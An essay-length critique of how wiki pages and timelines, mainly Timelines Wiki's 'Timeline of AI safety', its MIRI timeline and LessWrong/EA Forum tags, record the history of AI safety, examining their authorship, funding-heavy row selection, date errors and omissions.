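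In the narrative, the institute came out of a conversation in 2000, and Yudkowsky began full-time research on AI risk only after founding it. The wiki page puts the research first and presents the institute as its natural result, without mentioning Atkins, Stoeckel or Thiel's money. It then describes the institute as the largest organisation studying these problems, with a growing role "until the present day". It leaves out Bostrom's institute in Oxford, which Muehlhauser had named as the only other major one in the world, and his admission that he gave more space to a colleague. The page also presents the institute as the outcome of the history without disclosing that the institute's own people had organised the wiki work.

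Haste and the need to link sentences together can explain every change, without any intention to mislead. A few hurried writers were summarising a long post as one item in a list of more than a hundred. They replaced the quotations with linking phrases such as "soon after" and "this has led to", which made the summary more whiggish than the post in a way Butterfield would have recognised.

The manager had counted on readers to improve the pages, and a commenter on the report had asked whether anyone was checking that edits to the prose didn't make it less accurate. Editors of the history page improved its prose but didn't correct its existing inaccuracies. According to the revision history, they changed "stem in" to "stems from", fixed the spelling of "peer-reviewed" and changed the tense in a sentence about Good. The page still has Vinge's dates the wrong way round, omits Turing's lecture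 and calls the institute the "natural result". All three mistakes would have been easy to find, since the first line names the page's source.

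## The Timeline of AI safety on Timelines Wiki, 2017 to 2026

Issa Rice wrote *Timeline of AI safety* in 2017, five years after Luke Muehlhauser's chronology of the field. Vipul Naik later expanded it considerably, and Sebastian Sanchez added graphs. It now has 296 rows, compared with Muehlhauser's thirteen entries. It begins with a Jewish legend about a golem, listed under 1630 to 1650, and ends with a May 2025 interview with Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Muehlhauser looked for the first appearance of each idea. Rice and Naik also list organisations, conferences, grants, newsletters and films, usually with a type such as "publication" or "funding" and a few sentences of description.

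### Who made it and who paid

The page is part of Timelines Wiki, which has chronologies of subjects from global health to technology startups. In *Portfolio of Issa Rice*, Rice says that he hosts the site but has written only a small fraction of it, and that he thinks Sanchez wrote most of it. Rice's own pages include timelines of MIRI, the Against Malaria Foundation, Bitcoin and the Cato Institute.

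He recommends writing a timeline as a first step in understanding any topic. The writer can start out confused and read things in any order, because the result will be chronological anyway. He thinks many people skip this step and stay confused because they don't know the basic events. A timeline made this way is closer to a careful student's notes than to an expert's judgement. Rice was deciding whether to work on AI safety when he started AI Watch, a database of the field's people and organisations, in October 2017. He had kept hearing that the world had only about sixty AI safety researchers, but nobody who said so had produced a list.

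Naik pays people for research and writing, and he publishes the payments. One page, *Contract work related to topic Data for Vipul Naik*, lists the worker, task, date and fee for each job. In March 2025, for example, Rice earned $60 for five hours of programming on nutrition data. The timeline also links to its own funding information. Rice says he worked on global health for Naik to get research experience, build savings and work with Naik. He sometimes found the work demotivating because he had never been a "true believer" in that cause, and he calls AI safety his main interest. Muehlhauser had expected that volunteers alone would never write his encyclopedia, and Naik's wiki is modest evidence that Muehlhauser was right about the need for pay.

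Rice also wrote several Wikipedia articles on global health. He writes about timelines as a way to learn and to answer questions. Disputes at Wikipedia may also have contributed to the founding of Timelines Wiki, but this is a guess, and Rice doesn't mention it as a reason. Wikipedia requires paid editors to disclose who pays them, and some of its volunteers dislike paid editing even with disclosure, so a separate wiki would have been a convenient way to avoid both problems.

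Naik also reviews other contributors' work. On *Talk:Timeline of wikis* (2024), he noted that the only fairly famous wiki he couldn't find was Scholarpedia, and a tick beside the remark suggests that somebody then added it. On *Talk:Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2024), he complained that readers could not tell why MIRI had changed its focus around 2023, and he wanted the page to mention ChatGPT. Such reviews can catch missing entries, but only those the reviewer already knows about, and Naik is also a co-author and pays contributors.

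### Five periods

The page opens with a table that divides the history of AI safety into five periods. The first includes Turing's 1950 paper.

| Period | The makers' description, shortened | Rows | Rows per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 1950 | Fictional portrayals only | 8 | under 0.1 |
| 1950 to 2000 | Scientific speculation and fiction | 16 | 0.3 |
| 2000 to 2012 | First organisations, close to transhumanism | 25 | 2 |
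| 2013 to November 2022 | Mainstreaming, separation from transhumanism | 199 | 20 |
| From ChatGPT to May 2025 | Explosion of AI in the public consciousness | 48 | 19 |

(Transhumanism is the movement that wants to use technology to take people beyond their present biological limits.)

The first description doesn't fit the rows below it, which classify Samuel Butler's 1863 letter and a 1948 work by John von Neumann as publications rather than fiction. A reader who stops at the summary will therefore date the first scientific interest too late. The summary also says the early stories warned of robots that escape human control through stupidity or "lack of goal alignment", a phrase that no reader of those stories would have used at the time.

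Two of the four breaks between periods are events in the history of one organisation. The third period starts with the founding of the Singularity Institute in 2000, and the fourth with its change of name to MIRI in 2013. Dropping "Singularity" from the name is a good symbol of leaving transhumanism behind, but a weaker marker for the start of "mainstreaming". The timeline has only six rows for 2013, and none of them records the name change. They cover a book by Muehlhauser, a change in MIRI's strategy, the launches of two institutes, a blog post on effective altruism and a popular book by James Barrat.

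A better break would have been January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. In their row on the conference, the timeline's makers quote Nate Soares of MIRI, who called it the "turning point" at which top academics began to pay attention to the risk. A break in 2015 would have made the fourth period about academics, with MIRI as one of several organisations trying to reach them.

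A table of highlights for each year from 2013 to 2023 follows the periods. Rice posted part of it on LessWrong and asked for corrections. One reader praised the effort but wondered why he had begun in 2013, when the earlier events, from Turing, von Neumann and Good to the founding of the institute, were arguably the interesting ones. The full timeline has rows for all of these, but the reader had mistaken the summary's starting point for that of the whole history.

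The highlights for 2017 also include Rice's own database, AI Watch, in the same sentence as the Asilomar conference, where researchers agreed on 23 principles for AI. Rice's name appears in the references for the AI Watch row, so the connection is not hidden, but few other people would have listed a new database among the highlights of that year.

### Sixty rows about money

The timeline's creators list their inclusion rules, which Muehlhauser's helpers on the LessWrong wiki did not do. They try to include the launch of every AI safety organisation and most AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism. For the years before 2000, they want all the important fiction and scientific speculation. After 2000 they are more selective, and prefer commentary that is fairly notable or that changed the conversation "in specific communities".

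The rule on grants has a large effect. Of the 296 rows, 116 are publications, 60 are about funding and 34 are about organisations. Thirty of the funding rows are grants from Open Philanthropy. All 60 funding rows date from between July 2015 and November 2022, and they make up 30 per cent of the rows in the fourth period. Without them, that period would have 14 rows a year instead of 20. Fourteen a year is still seven times the rate of the previous period, so the funding rows exaggerate the growth of the field but don't account for it.

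The timeline's makers had easy access to grant data. Naik had created the Donations List Website, which records gifts by foundations and individuals, and Rice had collected and processed data for it. Twenty-nine of the timeline's citations link to a single filtered list of Open Philanthropy's donations. An editor can add a grant from such a list with just a date and an amount, but needs an opinion about the research to add a paper. One of the makers acknowledges this difficulty in a note on what is missing, saying that some work by Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, should probably go in, "but I don't know enough to decide which things are most important".

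The rows for 2017 show the result. Nine of the 25 are about money, and only one describes technical research, a set of simple test environments from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. There is no row for the paper in which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour, a method OpenAI later used to make ChatGPT. MIRI's paper on "logical induction", which concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, appears only because Open Philanthropy gave it as a reason for a grant. The research organisation Ought appears in seven funding rows, but no row records its launch, which is on the makers' list of things to add.

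The timeline also lacks early funding. The makers name Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders in their summary of 2000 to 2012, but no row records a gift from either in that period. The first funding row is from July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute made grants from $10 million given by Elon Musk. The funding rows end in November 2022, and the last four all concern the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had promised large sums to AI safety. Funding continued after that, and the makers warn that they may not have added recent grants yet, though the warning is easy to overlook.

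In December 2017 one reader, Evan Sandhoefner, treated the number of entries as a measure of progress. He posted a picture of the part up to 2002, then about a fifth of the timeline, to illustrate how progress on AI safety was accelerating. Those years now have about a tenth of the rows. But an entry for a grant shows only that a funder paid for some work, which may have failed.

The makers also counted Google Scholar results for each year. Their counts for "artificial intelligence safety" rise from 683 in 1980 to 52,700 in 2019. For "friendly artificial intelligence" they found 463 results in 1980, two decades before Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*. The search probably matched any text containing all three words, such as an article about a user-friendly program. These counts are therefore weak evidence of how AI safety grew as a field.

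### The rows that came from Muehlhauser

The *Timeline of AI safety* has 24 rows covering the four centuries before the Singularity Institute's founding in July 2000, and they draw largely on the reading of Muehlhauser and his assistants. Eleven rows cite something by Muehlhauser. Six of these cite his 2012 timeline, three cite a 2013 post he wrote for MIRI's blog about the legal scholar Richard Posner, and the other two cite another blog post and a comment on LessWrong. Three further rows cite a page by Mitchell Howe, a LessWrong post and the LessWrong wiki's summary of Muehlhauser's series, "History of AI Risk Thought". Eight of the remaining ten have no numbered reference.

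The timeline includes some works because the sources it borrows from mention them. Its makers note that the MIRI post on Posner listed Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* and a 1996 book by Blay Whitby on the ethics of AI as earlier work. Posner's 2004 book also has a row, which quotes Muehlhauser's post. Muehlhauser found Posner interesting because Posner seemed to have thought about AI independently of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser's original list lacked this kind of evidence of independent thinking, but the quotation also comes from Muehlhauser, and the makers have not looked for more such evidence.

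The page's references include access dates, which suggest the order of borrowing. The editors accessed the LessWrong wiki page on 28 July 2017 and Muehlhauser's timeline on 14 September 2019, so the first version apparently relied on the LessWrong summary, and the editors turned to Muehlhauser's fuller list two years later.

Rice and Naik do not repeat the summary's mistake about Vinge's dates. They cite the page for the claim that his essay popularised the idea of an intelligence explosion, but they give the correct year, 1993.

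The timeline's makers did less well with Turing and Good. Nine of Muehlhauser's thirteen entries reappear in some form, including a thriller about a computer worm. The four missing entries are Turing's 1951 lecture on machine takeover and three pieces by Good from 1959, 1970 and 1982. The makers instead include Turing's 1950 paper and Good's 1965 article. Their row on Turing covers his test for human-level intelligence and its later use in benchmarks, but doesn't mention danger. They do keep Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. But they write that he "originates" the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, although Muehlhauser, whom they often cite, had found it in Good's 1959 lecture.

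That thriller is Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1*, and its row is a quotation from Muehlhauser that includes the phrase "treacherous turn". Nothing in the row indicates that Bostrom coined the phrase later, and the phrase doesn't appear in the row on his book, so a newcomer could reasonably think people were discussing treacherous turns in 1977.

Timelines Wiki also gets an author's name wrong. Muehlhauser had included a 1966 book by C. Maxwell Cade, who foresaw nations handing their decisions to machines until a single authority ruled the world, but the wiki lists the author as "Cecil Maxwell". Cade's first name was Cecil, so somebody probably looked up the full name and then left off the surname. Readers who search a library catalogue under Maxwell may not find the book.

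The makers corrected one of Muehlhauser's stranger omissions by adding Norbert Wiener's 1960 article. They mention that a LessWrong user noticed its similarity to Yudkowsky's ideas in 2013, which shows a resemblance but not a connection. They also quote the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote in 2016 that Wiener had stated the problem clearly and that it was still unsolved. This is better evidence of a connection, since it shows that a leading AI researcher had Wiener in mind by then. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared the same year, but the quotation doesn't show that the engineers who wrote it were also thinking of Wiener. The timeline still omits Samuel's reply to Wiener.

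### The neighbours

The Timeline of AI safety defines AI safety as "the field focused on reducing risks from artificial intelligence". This definition includes research on fairness, such as testing whether a court's software wrongly rates black defendants as more dangerous than white ones, but no row is about such research. The timeline mostly covers concern about AI escaping human control, as MIRI, LessWrong and effective altruism have understood it.

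The timeline has three rows on machine ethics. In 1987 the journalist Mitchell Waldrop introduced the term in *AI Magazine*, arguing that machines would embody values whether or not their programmers intended it. A symposium in 2005 defined the field, and Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen published *Moral Machines* in 2008. The timeline has no later rows on machine ethics, though researchers kept publishing about it. A reader could therefore mistake it for an early stage of AI safety that ended when better-funded researchers arrived.

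In a few places the makers explain what they count as AI safety. They include Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence partly to warn readers not to confuse it with Russell's similarly named centre at Berkeley, and they note that the Stanford institute has a broader purpose than safety. They write that AI safety advocates saw the Paris summit of February 2025 as a major step backward, partly because participants worried more about inclusion, jobs and the environment than about losing control of AI. They date "safetywashing", a term for companies exaggerating their concern for safety, from a 2022 LessWrong post that proposed the word, which had not caught on there before. They also mention a claim that people in AI ethics had used it by 2018, in conversations on Twitter and perhaps Slack.

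Safety engineering, the older discipline of making aircraft, power stations and software reliable, hardly appears in the timeline. One reader of Rice's post said that a similar timeline for "near-term safety engineering" would have supplied a good part of a paper he was writing, and he evidently didn't expect this one to cover it. Related work is sometimes included because it received a grant. The computer scientists Aleksander Madry, Dawn Song and David Wagner, who study adversarial robustness (how well a system withstands inputs designed to fool it), first appear in February 2021, when Open Philanthropy gave them money.

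Almost everything in the timeline is in English. The golem legend and Karel Čapek's Czech play of 1920 come from other languages, but no later text in another language has its own row. China appears as a subject in which effective altruists might specialise, as a signatory of an international declaration in 2023, and through a Chinese edition of an English newsletter. The list of possible additions includes "Translations of Superintelligence?"

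The timeline has no row for the release of an AI system before February 2019, when OpenAI unveiled its language model GPT-2. It omits the 2016 victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over one of the world's best Go players. It has no rows for 2012, although a neural network's success in an image-recognition contest that autumn changed the direction of AI research. Timelines Wiki has separate pages for artificial intelligence and machine learning, so the makers had a reason to leave such events out. But readers see people becoming worried, organising and raising money without seeing the advances in AI that they were responding to.

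Critics fare better than they did in 2012. The timeline has rows for Mark Zuckerberg calling talk of doomsday "pretty irresponsible", the AI researcher Oren Etzioni's 2016 article against Bostrom's book, Robin Hanson's doubts about human extinction, and a website by two researchers who expect AI to be easy to control. The makers attach rebuttals to several of these rows, but they also mention the researcher Quintin Pope's long point-by-point reply to a 2023 podcast in which Yudkowsky predicted catastrophe.

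### References, dates and admitted gaps

The timeline's many references are its main strength, and readers can use them to find some of its errors. For example, the makers date DeepMind's test environments to 5 March 2017, but DeepMind released them in late November 2017. One of the makers' references is a news report from that December, which they looked up on 5 March 2020. Somebody seems to have copied the day and month from the access date.

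References can also look stronger than they are. The makers write that *Superintelligence* would have "tremendous impact" on the status of AI safety, then quote Dafoe and Russell, who praise the book for explaining clearly why superintelligent AI might be dangerous, not for its influence. They also write that *Concrete Problems* "would become a landmark". The footnote cites an annual review of the field, but the line it quotes is a remark that weak contributions might raise the paper's citation count while using up scarce money. Both judgements are probably correct, but they are narrative sentences in Danto's sense, so they need evidence from later years.

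The makers often say when they are unsure. They could find no launch announcement for the Stanford Center for AI Safety, so they used the oldest archived copy of its web page, from October 2018, and explained this. They also disclose a conflict of interest in their account of Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who defended policies under which AI companies set their own conditions for continuing development. They note that he was married to the president of Anthropic, which had adopted such a policy. Rice prefers to work on his own computer, so the wiki records his changes only in large batches, but the page directs readers to a detailed history kept elsewhere.

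The page lists its gaps with unusual candor. Some are single events, such as the film *The Matrix*. Others concern the substance of the field, such as "when did the different approaches to alignment come along?" The timeline's 296 rows don't answer that question, which would be central to any history of the research. Another gap is the gradual change of name from "friendly AI" to "AI safety" and "AI alignment", which the makers think probably deserves a place but find hard to pin down as an event. They would also like to add more of Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into releasing it, but they have no dates for them.

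These last two items suggest that an entry needs a date to be included, a rule the makers never state because the format imposes it. Grants and website launches have dates, but a slow change in what researchers believe does not, and neither does a method that several people worked out over a few years. Even a better-informed compiler would have trouble fitting these into a table and would have to write a paragraph about them somewhere else.

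### After ChatGPT

The makers revise old years as well as adding new ones. They have changed the entries for 2020 as later events gave them new reasons to care about that year. In June 2025, one of them looked up a Twitter account that jokes about human extinction, and the account now has a row under October 2020, when it opened. Somebody had earlier extended the row on the people who left OpenAI at the end of 2020, adding a critical letter that came out almost three years later.

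The timeline covers recent years unevenly, with 28 rows for 2023, five for 2024 and eleven for the first five months of 2025. The rows for 2023 are long and well sourced, but they follow events largely through one forum, LessWrong. Of the 48 rows since the release of ChatGPT, 26 mention it. The row on President Biden's executive order on AI, for instance, describes the order's contents in one sentence, names a single section, and then directs readers to two pieces by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

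This dependence may explain why the timeline omits a statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. The one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signatories included the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The timeline's row for that date instead records that Apollo Research, a new organisation for testing AI systems, announced its launch on LessWrong.

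The compilers recorded no events from June to December 2024, though plenty happened in AI safety in those months. The European Union's AI Act came into force that August, and in September the governor of California vetoed a bill on the safety of large AI models that had divided the industry. A contributor to *Talk:Timeline of wikis* noticed a similar gap in that timeline, where several recent years had no events, and wondered whether not much had been happening.

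The last row is for 28 May 2025. The row above it covers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, and still lists the book as "scheduled for release on September 16, 2025".

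## The timeline of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017 to 2024

Issa Rice also wrote a timeline of a single organisation. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (Rice, 2017) lists events at and around MIRI. Rice posted a link to it on LessWrong in July 2017. The post got 9 points and no comments, according to GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum. The EA Forum wiki's entry on MIRI later cited the timeline.

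The people behind the timeline had reasons to be kind to MIRI. Rice's main interest was AI safety, and Vipul Naik had once done work for MIRI with Luke Muehlhauser. Readers can learn of Naik's work only from a note on missing topics, where he says MIRI would probably no longer sponsor it. The rows up to 2021 are still less flattering than these connections suggest.

### Questions for aimless readers

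Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* opens with "sample questions", an experiment for people who arrive "aimlessly". It suggests three that readers can answer from the rows: when the institute held its Singularity Summits (its annual conference), how its mission changed, and what it did in its first ten years. It describes that decade as the time before Muehlhauser joined and before Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote his critique, so readers learn about a critic before they reach the first row.

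The makers also list two questions they think the page can't answer yet. One is when the big donations arrived. Editors have since added several, including about $15.6 million from an anonymous donor in 2021. The other is whether MIRI had "done more things" in 2010–2013 or in 2014–2017. Counting rows to answer this would mostly measure which records Rice could find. Twenty-five rows come from one list of workshops on MIRI's website, and 19 of those workshops took place after 2013. Another ten rows cover the ownership of web domains.

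### Founders and directors

The timeline's opening rows make the institute look like the product of one man, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The first row is his birth on 11 September 1979, which is relevant only in hindsight. The next nine rows, before the founding of the Singularity Institute in July 2000, all concern Yudkowsky, his writings or his mailing lists. His co-founders, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, first appear on the day of the founding.

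The summary table starts in 1998, with papers by Yudkowsky on how to create a superhuman AI. This beginning is awkward for a safety organisation, but it is accurate. In a strategy update, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, acknowledged that the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible and assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality (MIRI, 2024). Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to the safety problem around 2003.

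The summary has eight overlapping periods, four of which are the terms of the institute's leaders: Tyler Emerson, Michael Vassar, Muehlhauser and Nate Soares. This division implies that leaders shaped the institute's history. The timeline's makers credit Emerson's leadership with the first Singularity Summit, the move to the San Francisco Bay Area and the support of Peter Thiel, but their list of things still to add includes the question "who is Tyler Emerson?" Vassar's term has no description. Muehlhauser's has the most favorable one, which credits him with "significantly turning MIRI around". Its three references are a post by his successor, a comment by Muehlhauser and a comment by a pseudonymous LessWrong user.

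Bourgon divided the same history by strategy. In his version, the institute built communities from about 2006 to 2012, worked on the mathematical theory of rational agents from 2013, and shifted to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. By 2024 it had made policy and communications its top focus. Readers of the timeline's summary would miss the last two changes, because both fall within a single period labeled with Soares's name, from 2015 to "present".

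### What a fundraiser would leave out

Four rows quote the purpose that the institute gave on Form 990, the annual tax return for American charities.

| First used | Stated purpose, shortened |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Create a friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2007 | Develop a safe, self-modifying general AI; support research and build a research community |
| 2010 | Develop the theory of safe, self-improving AI; support research; improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
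| 2013 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, through research, publicity, advice and, "as necessary", building one |

The institute's stated purpose went from making an AI to working out the theory of one, and then to making sure that any such machine did good. In 2013 the institute still reserved the right to build one. Few charities would publicize three rewrites of their purpose in thirteen years, but the timeline's rows show each change. Tax returns are a weak guide to what the staff were doing, though. The word "friendly" in the first version doesn't convey the urgency that Bourgon described, and the last wording in the series was in use until 2015.

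The timeline also includes projects that came to nothing. The institute launched Flare, a programming language meant to help in creating a superhuman AI, in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. The row on the cancellation doesn't include a reason, and only the launch appears in the summary table. In 2011 the institute told Karnofsky about a "Persistent Problems Group", which would assemble experts to make sense of research on subjects such as diet. The group doesn't appear in any later row. MIRI announced a research agenda on machine learning in July 2016 and largely set it aside a year later, after two researchers had left and a third had gone on leave.

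Four rows cover a theft of $118,803. Amy Willey Labenz, then an intern, uncovered it in November 2009, and a month later the institute made her its chief compliance officer, partly for that reason. Much of this account comes from a private message Labenz sent in 2022, which readers can't check. The other sources conflict. The institute attributed the loss to a contractor on its tax return, but Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that two former employees had stolen the money. He also dated the theft to 2010, after it had been discovered. A local newspaper reported an arrest in December 2009 over a loss of $51,000. The timeline's footnotes quote all of this without pointing out or resolving the contradictions.

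The row for Karnofsky's May 2012 critique gives his conclusion, that GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute, but not his reasons. Readers have to follow the link to learn that he doubted both its argument about dangerous AI and its competence as an organisation. Later rows cover grants from Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and which Karnofsky led. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its technical research, and three larger grants by 2020 brought the total to about $14 million. MIRI's annual fundraiser meanwhile shrank from $2.5 million in 2017 to about $600,000 in 2019, and the timeline includes MIRI's suggestion that its policy of keeping research secret had made MIRI harder for donors to judge.

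In a few places the timeline is too favorable to its subject, apparently by accident. Three rows cover Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, and in all three he persuaded the other player to let him out. In a 2008 blog post he wrote that he had played two more and lost both. The timeline omits those two because it has no dates for them, so readers see only his wins.

The timeline's claims about MIRI's influence come mostly from MIRI and people connected to it. The timeline says the Singularity Summit played "a key causal role" in the creation of the Future of Life Institute, citing a comment by Carl Shulman, who had worked at the Singularity Institute. For a claim about MIRI's effect on the donor Jaan Tallinn, it cites a MIRI blog post assessing MIRI's own impact. Both claims may well be true, but someone outside MIRI would need to confirm them.

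The timeline's description of the 2017 research programme is also milder than MIRI's own. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. The timeline's row on that post mentions "slow progress" and a need to change course.

### Twelve years in four sentences

This page has about a hundred rows on the years from 2000 to 2012. The summary table of the *Timeline of AI safety* gives the same years four sentences, which also cover other organisations. Both pages have the same row, word for word, on the founding of the Singularity Institute, so they differ in what they include rather than in the facts they give.

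The summary omits Flare, the theft and Karnofsky's critique. That is reasonable for a summary of a whole field, but readers lose some sense of how little money was involved. The summary names Thiel and Tallinn as "key funders", which may suggest large sums. In the winter of 2005–2006, Thiel matched other people's donations up to $100,000, less than the institute later lost to theft. Five years later, Tallinn and another donor matched donations up to $125,000. These amounts were small even for a charity, and they explain why a critic's opinion of its management could matter so much.

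The summary's claim that the mission evolved from creating friendly AI to "reducing the risk of unfriendly AI" is harder to defend. No mission statement in use before 2013 includes that aim. In 2012 the institute's stated purpose was still to develop the theory of a self-improving AI, with human survival as an additional aim. The summary presents a slow and incomplete retreat from building AI as a change of purpose completed before the period ended.

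A table of Google Scholar results on the MIRI page has a related fault. It counts results for "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" in every year since 2000, including the years before the institute took that name. The count rises from 6 in 2012 to 29 in 2013, but much of that rise may come from the name change rather than from growing interest.

### The rows that came later

According to a notice at the top, the timeline concentrates on the years before November 2021. Editors have since added much less reliable rows that extend it to June 2024. Most of the references for these rows have access dates from 2024.

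In one entry, Paul Christiano, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, responds to Yudkowsky on 19 June 2023. The correct year is 2022. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) was a reply to Yudkowsky's essay "AGI Ruin", published two weeks earlier. The timeline places the reply after Yudkowsky's podcast interview and *Time* article of early 2023, so Christiano appears to be answering a public campaign that hadn't yet begun. The editors also write that he stressed the importance of "societal and collaborative dynamics", but one of the first points in his reply is that the world might well respond in a totally unproductive way to a danger people agreed on.

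The timeline lists the Visible Thoughts Project under three dates. MIRI (2021) announced the project on 29 November 2021, offering to pay for transcripts of a text adventure game in which the author also wrote down the thoughts behind each step. MIRI hoped that a language model trained on them would produce readable reasoning of its own. It offered $200,000 for the first ten transcripts and $1 million for a hundred more. The timeline's row for the announcement is correct. A second row, for December, is based on MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021), which repeated the offer. A third is dated 25 April 2022, but its footnote gives the year as 2023. A reader who added up the sums would think MIRI had offered $2.4 million, twice the real amount.

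MIRI's staff wrote more bluntly about the project's end than the timeline's editors did. In MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the staff explained that they had hoped for a useful dataset and for someone who could build an organisation to produce it, since MIRI was short of capable managers. "Neither hope played out", they wrote. In the timeline's row on the project's end, the editors mention "numerous challenges" but leave out the search for a manager.

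The timeline's worst error concerns MIRI's biggest change of direction. On 4 January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably come before research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders had lost hope that technical solutions would arrive in time, and since the release of ChatGPT they had found the public and politicians more willing to listen. The timeline's row for 14 January instead reports "a shift towards more rigorous theoretical work and empirical validation". One of the row's two references, *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024), calls public communication and policy change MIRI's "new top priority". The row is closer to the view of MIRI's research manager, Lisa Thiergart, who dissented in a footnote to the announcement and wanted to keep a substantial focus on research.

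This mistake helps to explain why Naik, in *Talk:Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, found the change of focus unexplained. The row that should explain it describes a different change. The summary table's entry for "2013–present" describes MIRI as putting less effort into public outreach, although in May 2024 MIRI published a strategy for doing more of it (MIRI, 2024). The entry also still lists Soares as executive director. A row further down dates his replacement by Bourgon to April 2023, but MIRI had tried out the arrangement from February and made it official in June.

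The tone also changes. Rice's early rows are dry, but a May 2024 row on MIRI's answers to three official requests for comment ends with "This proactive engagement highlights MIRI's strategic involvement in shaping international AI governance." Another row, on a response to Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, takes the title to mean a technical property of AI systems. Its footnote dates the response to May 2023, a year before the essay came out. A person or a language model may have written such rows from titles alone, though the page has no information on how the editors worked.

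Rice never stated a rule for what this timeline should include. His list of missing items begins with how to cover publications, a large gap in the timeline of a research institute. The list also includes the old website for volunteers, who could help by giving the institute good ratings on Web of Trust, a service that scored the trustworthiness of websites. Rice thought details like this gave "a good flavor of what MIRI was like".

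Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* (2024) gives a rule for each of its 17 types of event, but it lists a 2019 conference twice and dates Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* to 2020 instead of 2017. The types include awards, open letters and video releases, all things the institute did, and none covers outsiders' opinions of it. Rice had a type called "Outside review", which he used for Karnofsky's critique and for the circulation of his own timeline in July 2017.

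## Wiki entries and tags on LessWrong and the EA Forum, 2020 to 2026

In September 2020 the LessWrong team began moving the forum's old wiki from separate software onto the forum itself. "History of AI Risk Thought", a page from 2012, was one of 573 pages moved. Users could already tag posts, and the team combined tags and wiki pages into a single kind of page. The EA Forum adopted the same design in 2021. Few of these pages are written as narratives. Readers get an idea of the past from which topics have a page, whom the definition mentions and which posts are listed first.

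### What happened to the old pages

LessWrong's team asked users for interviews about tagging, search and wikis in November 2019, and on 9 July 2020 it let users create their own tags. That autumn, it imported pages from the old wiki. LessWrong's *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki* lists 76 pages that the team made into new tags, 111 that it merged with existing tags, and 386 that it kept as "wiki-only" pages, which users cannot attach to posts. The team made a page wiki-only if it covered a minor concept, overlapped with another page or didn't describe a concept at all. It kept odd pages such as "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe" because it wanted to preserve anything of substance.

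"History of AI Risk Thought" and "Machine Ethics" both became wiki-only, as did the pages on Nick Bostrom and Robin Hanson. A user who wrote about the history of AI risk therefore could not file the post under the page on that subject. In August 2026 the list of tags on GreaterWrong included "History of Rationality", with 36 posts, but no tag for the history of AI safety. Nor had anyone left a comment on the discussion page of AI Alignment Forum's *History of AI Risk Thought*. (The Alignment Forum is a companion site for researchers that shares its entries with LessWrong.)

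### How a post gets its place

LessWrong's *Tagging FAQ* contains the rules for tags. Any user can create a tag, which should fit at least three good posts, preferably by two or more authors. The team reviews new tags and changes or deletes duplicates and weak ones. Any user can then attach a tag to any post, including other people's.

Attaching a tag to a post counts as a vote that the tag is relevant, and other users can vote for or against it. Votes count for more when they come from users with more karma, the score users earn when others upvote their posts and comments. The post keeps the tag only while the total is above zero.

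The same totals determine the default order of posts on the tag's page, so a more relevant post can appear above a more popular one. A commenter on *What norms about tagging should the EA Forum have* gave the example of the "Forecasting" tag, where a forecasting newsletter came above a more popular post about grants.

Any user can also edit the definition, and a history button shows earlier versions. LessWrong's team encourages editors to write as they would speak, since they don't have to make every sentence as defensible as on Wikipedia. The team has the final say on which tags exist and how they are described, and occasionally overrides the votes. It may refuse tags for heavily politicised topics, even if the forum has posts about them, because it thinks they attract bad conversations.

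A newcomer who hovers over a link to an entry normally sees its first paragraph. The page itself shows the full text, followed by the posts with the highest relevance scores. So an editor who writes the first paragraph, or a few high-karma users who vote on the posts, can decide most of what a hurried reader learns.

The team introduced tags to keep old posts in use, and this makes it easy to read later ideas into them. A user today can file a post from 2008 under a term coined in 2019, and the label won't show that the term is newer. LessWrong also has a setting that makes a link always display a tag's latest name. Editors have renamed "Paperclip maximizer", the imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips, as "Squiggle Maximizer", so a link to the old name that used this setting would now display the new one. Quentin Skinner's objection applies when a reader takes a label as a description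 of what the author was trying to do, but it has little force against a label that only helps people find a post.

### The EA Forum pays a writer

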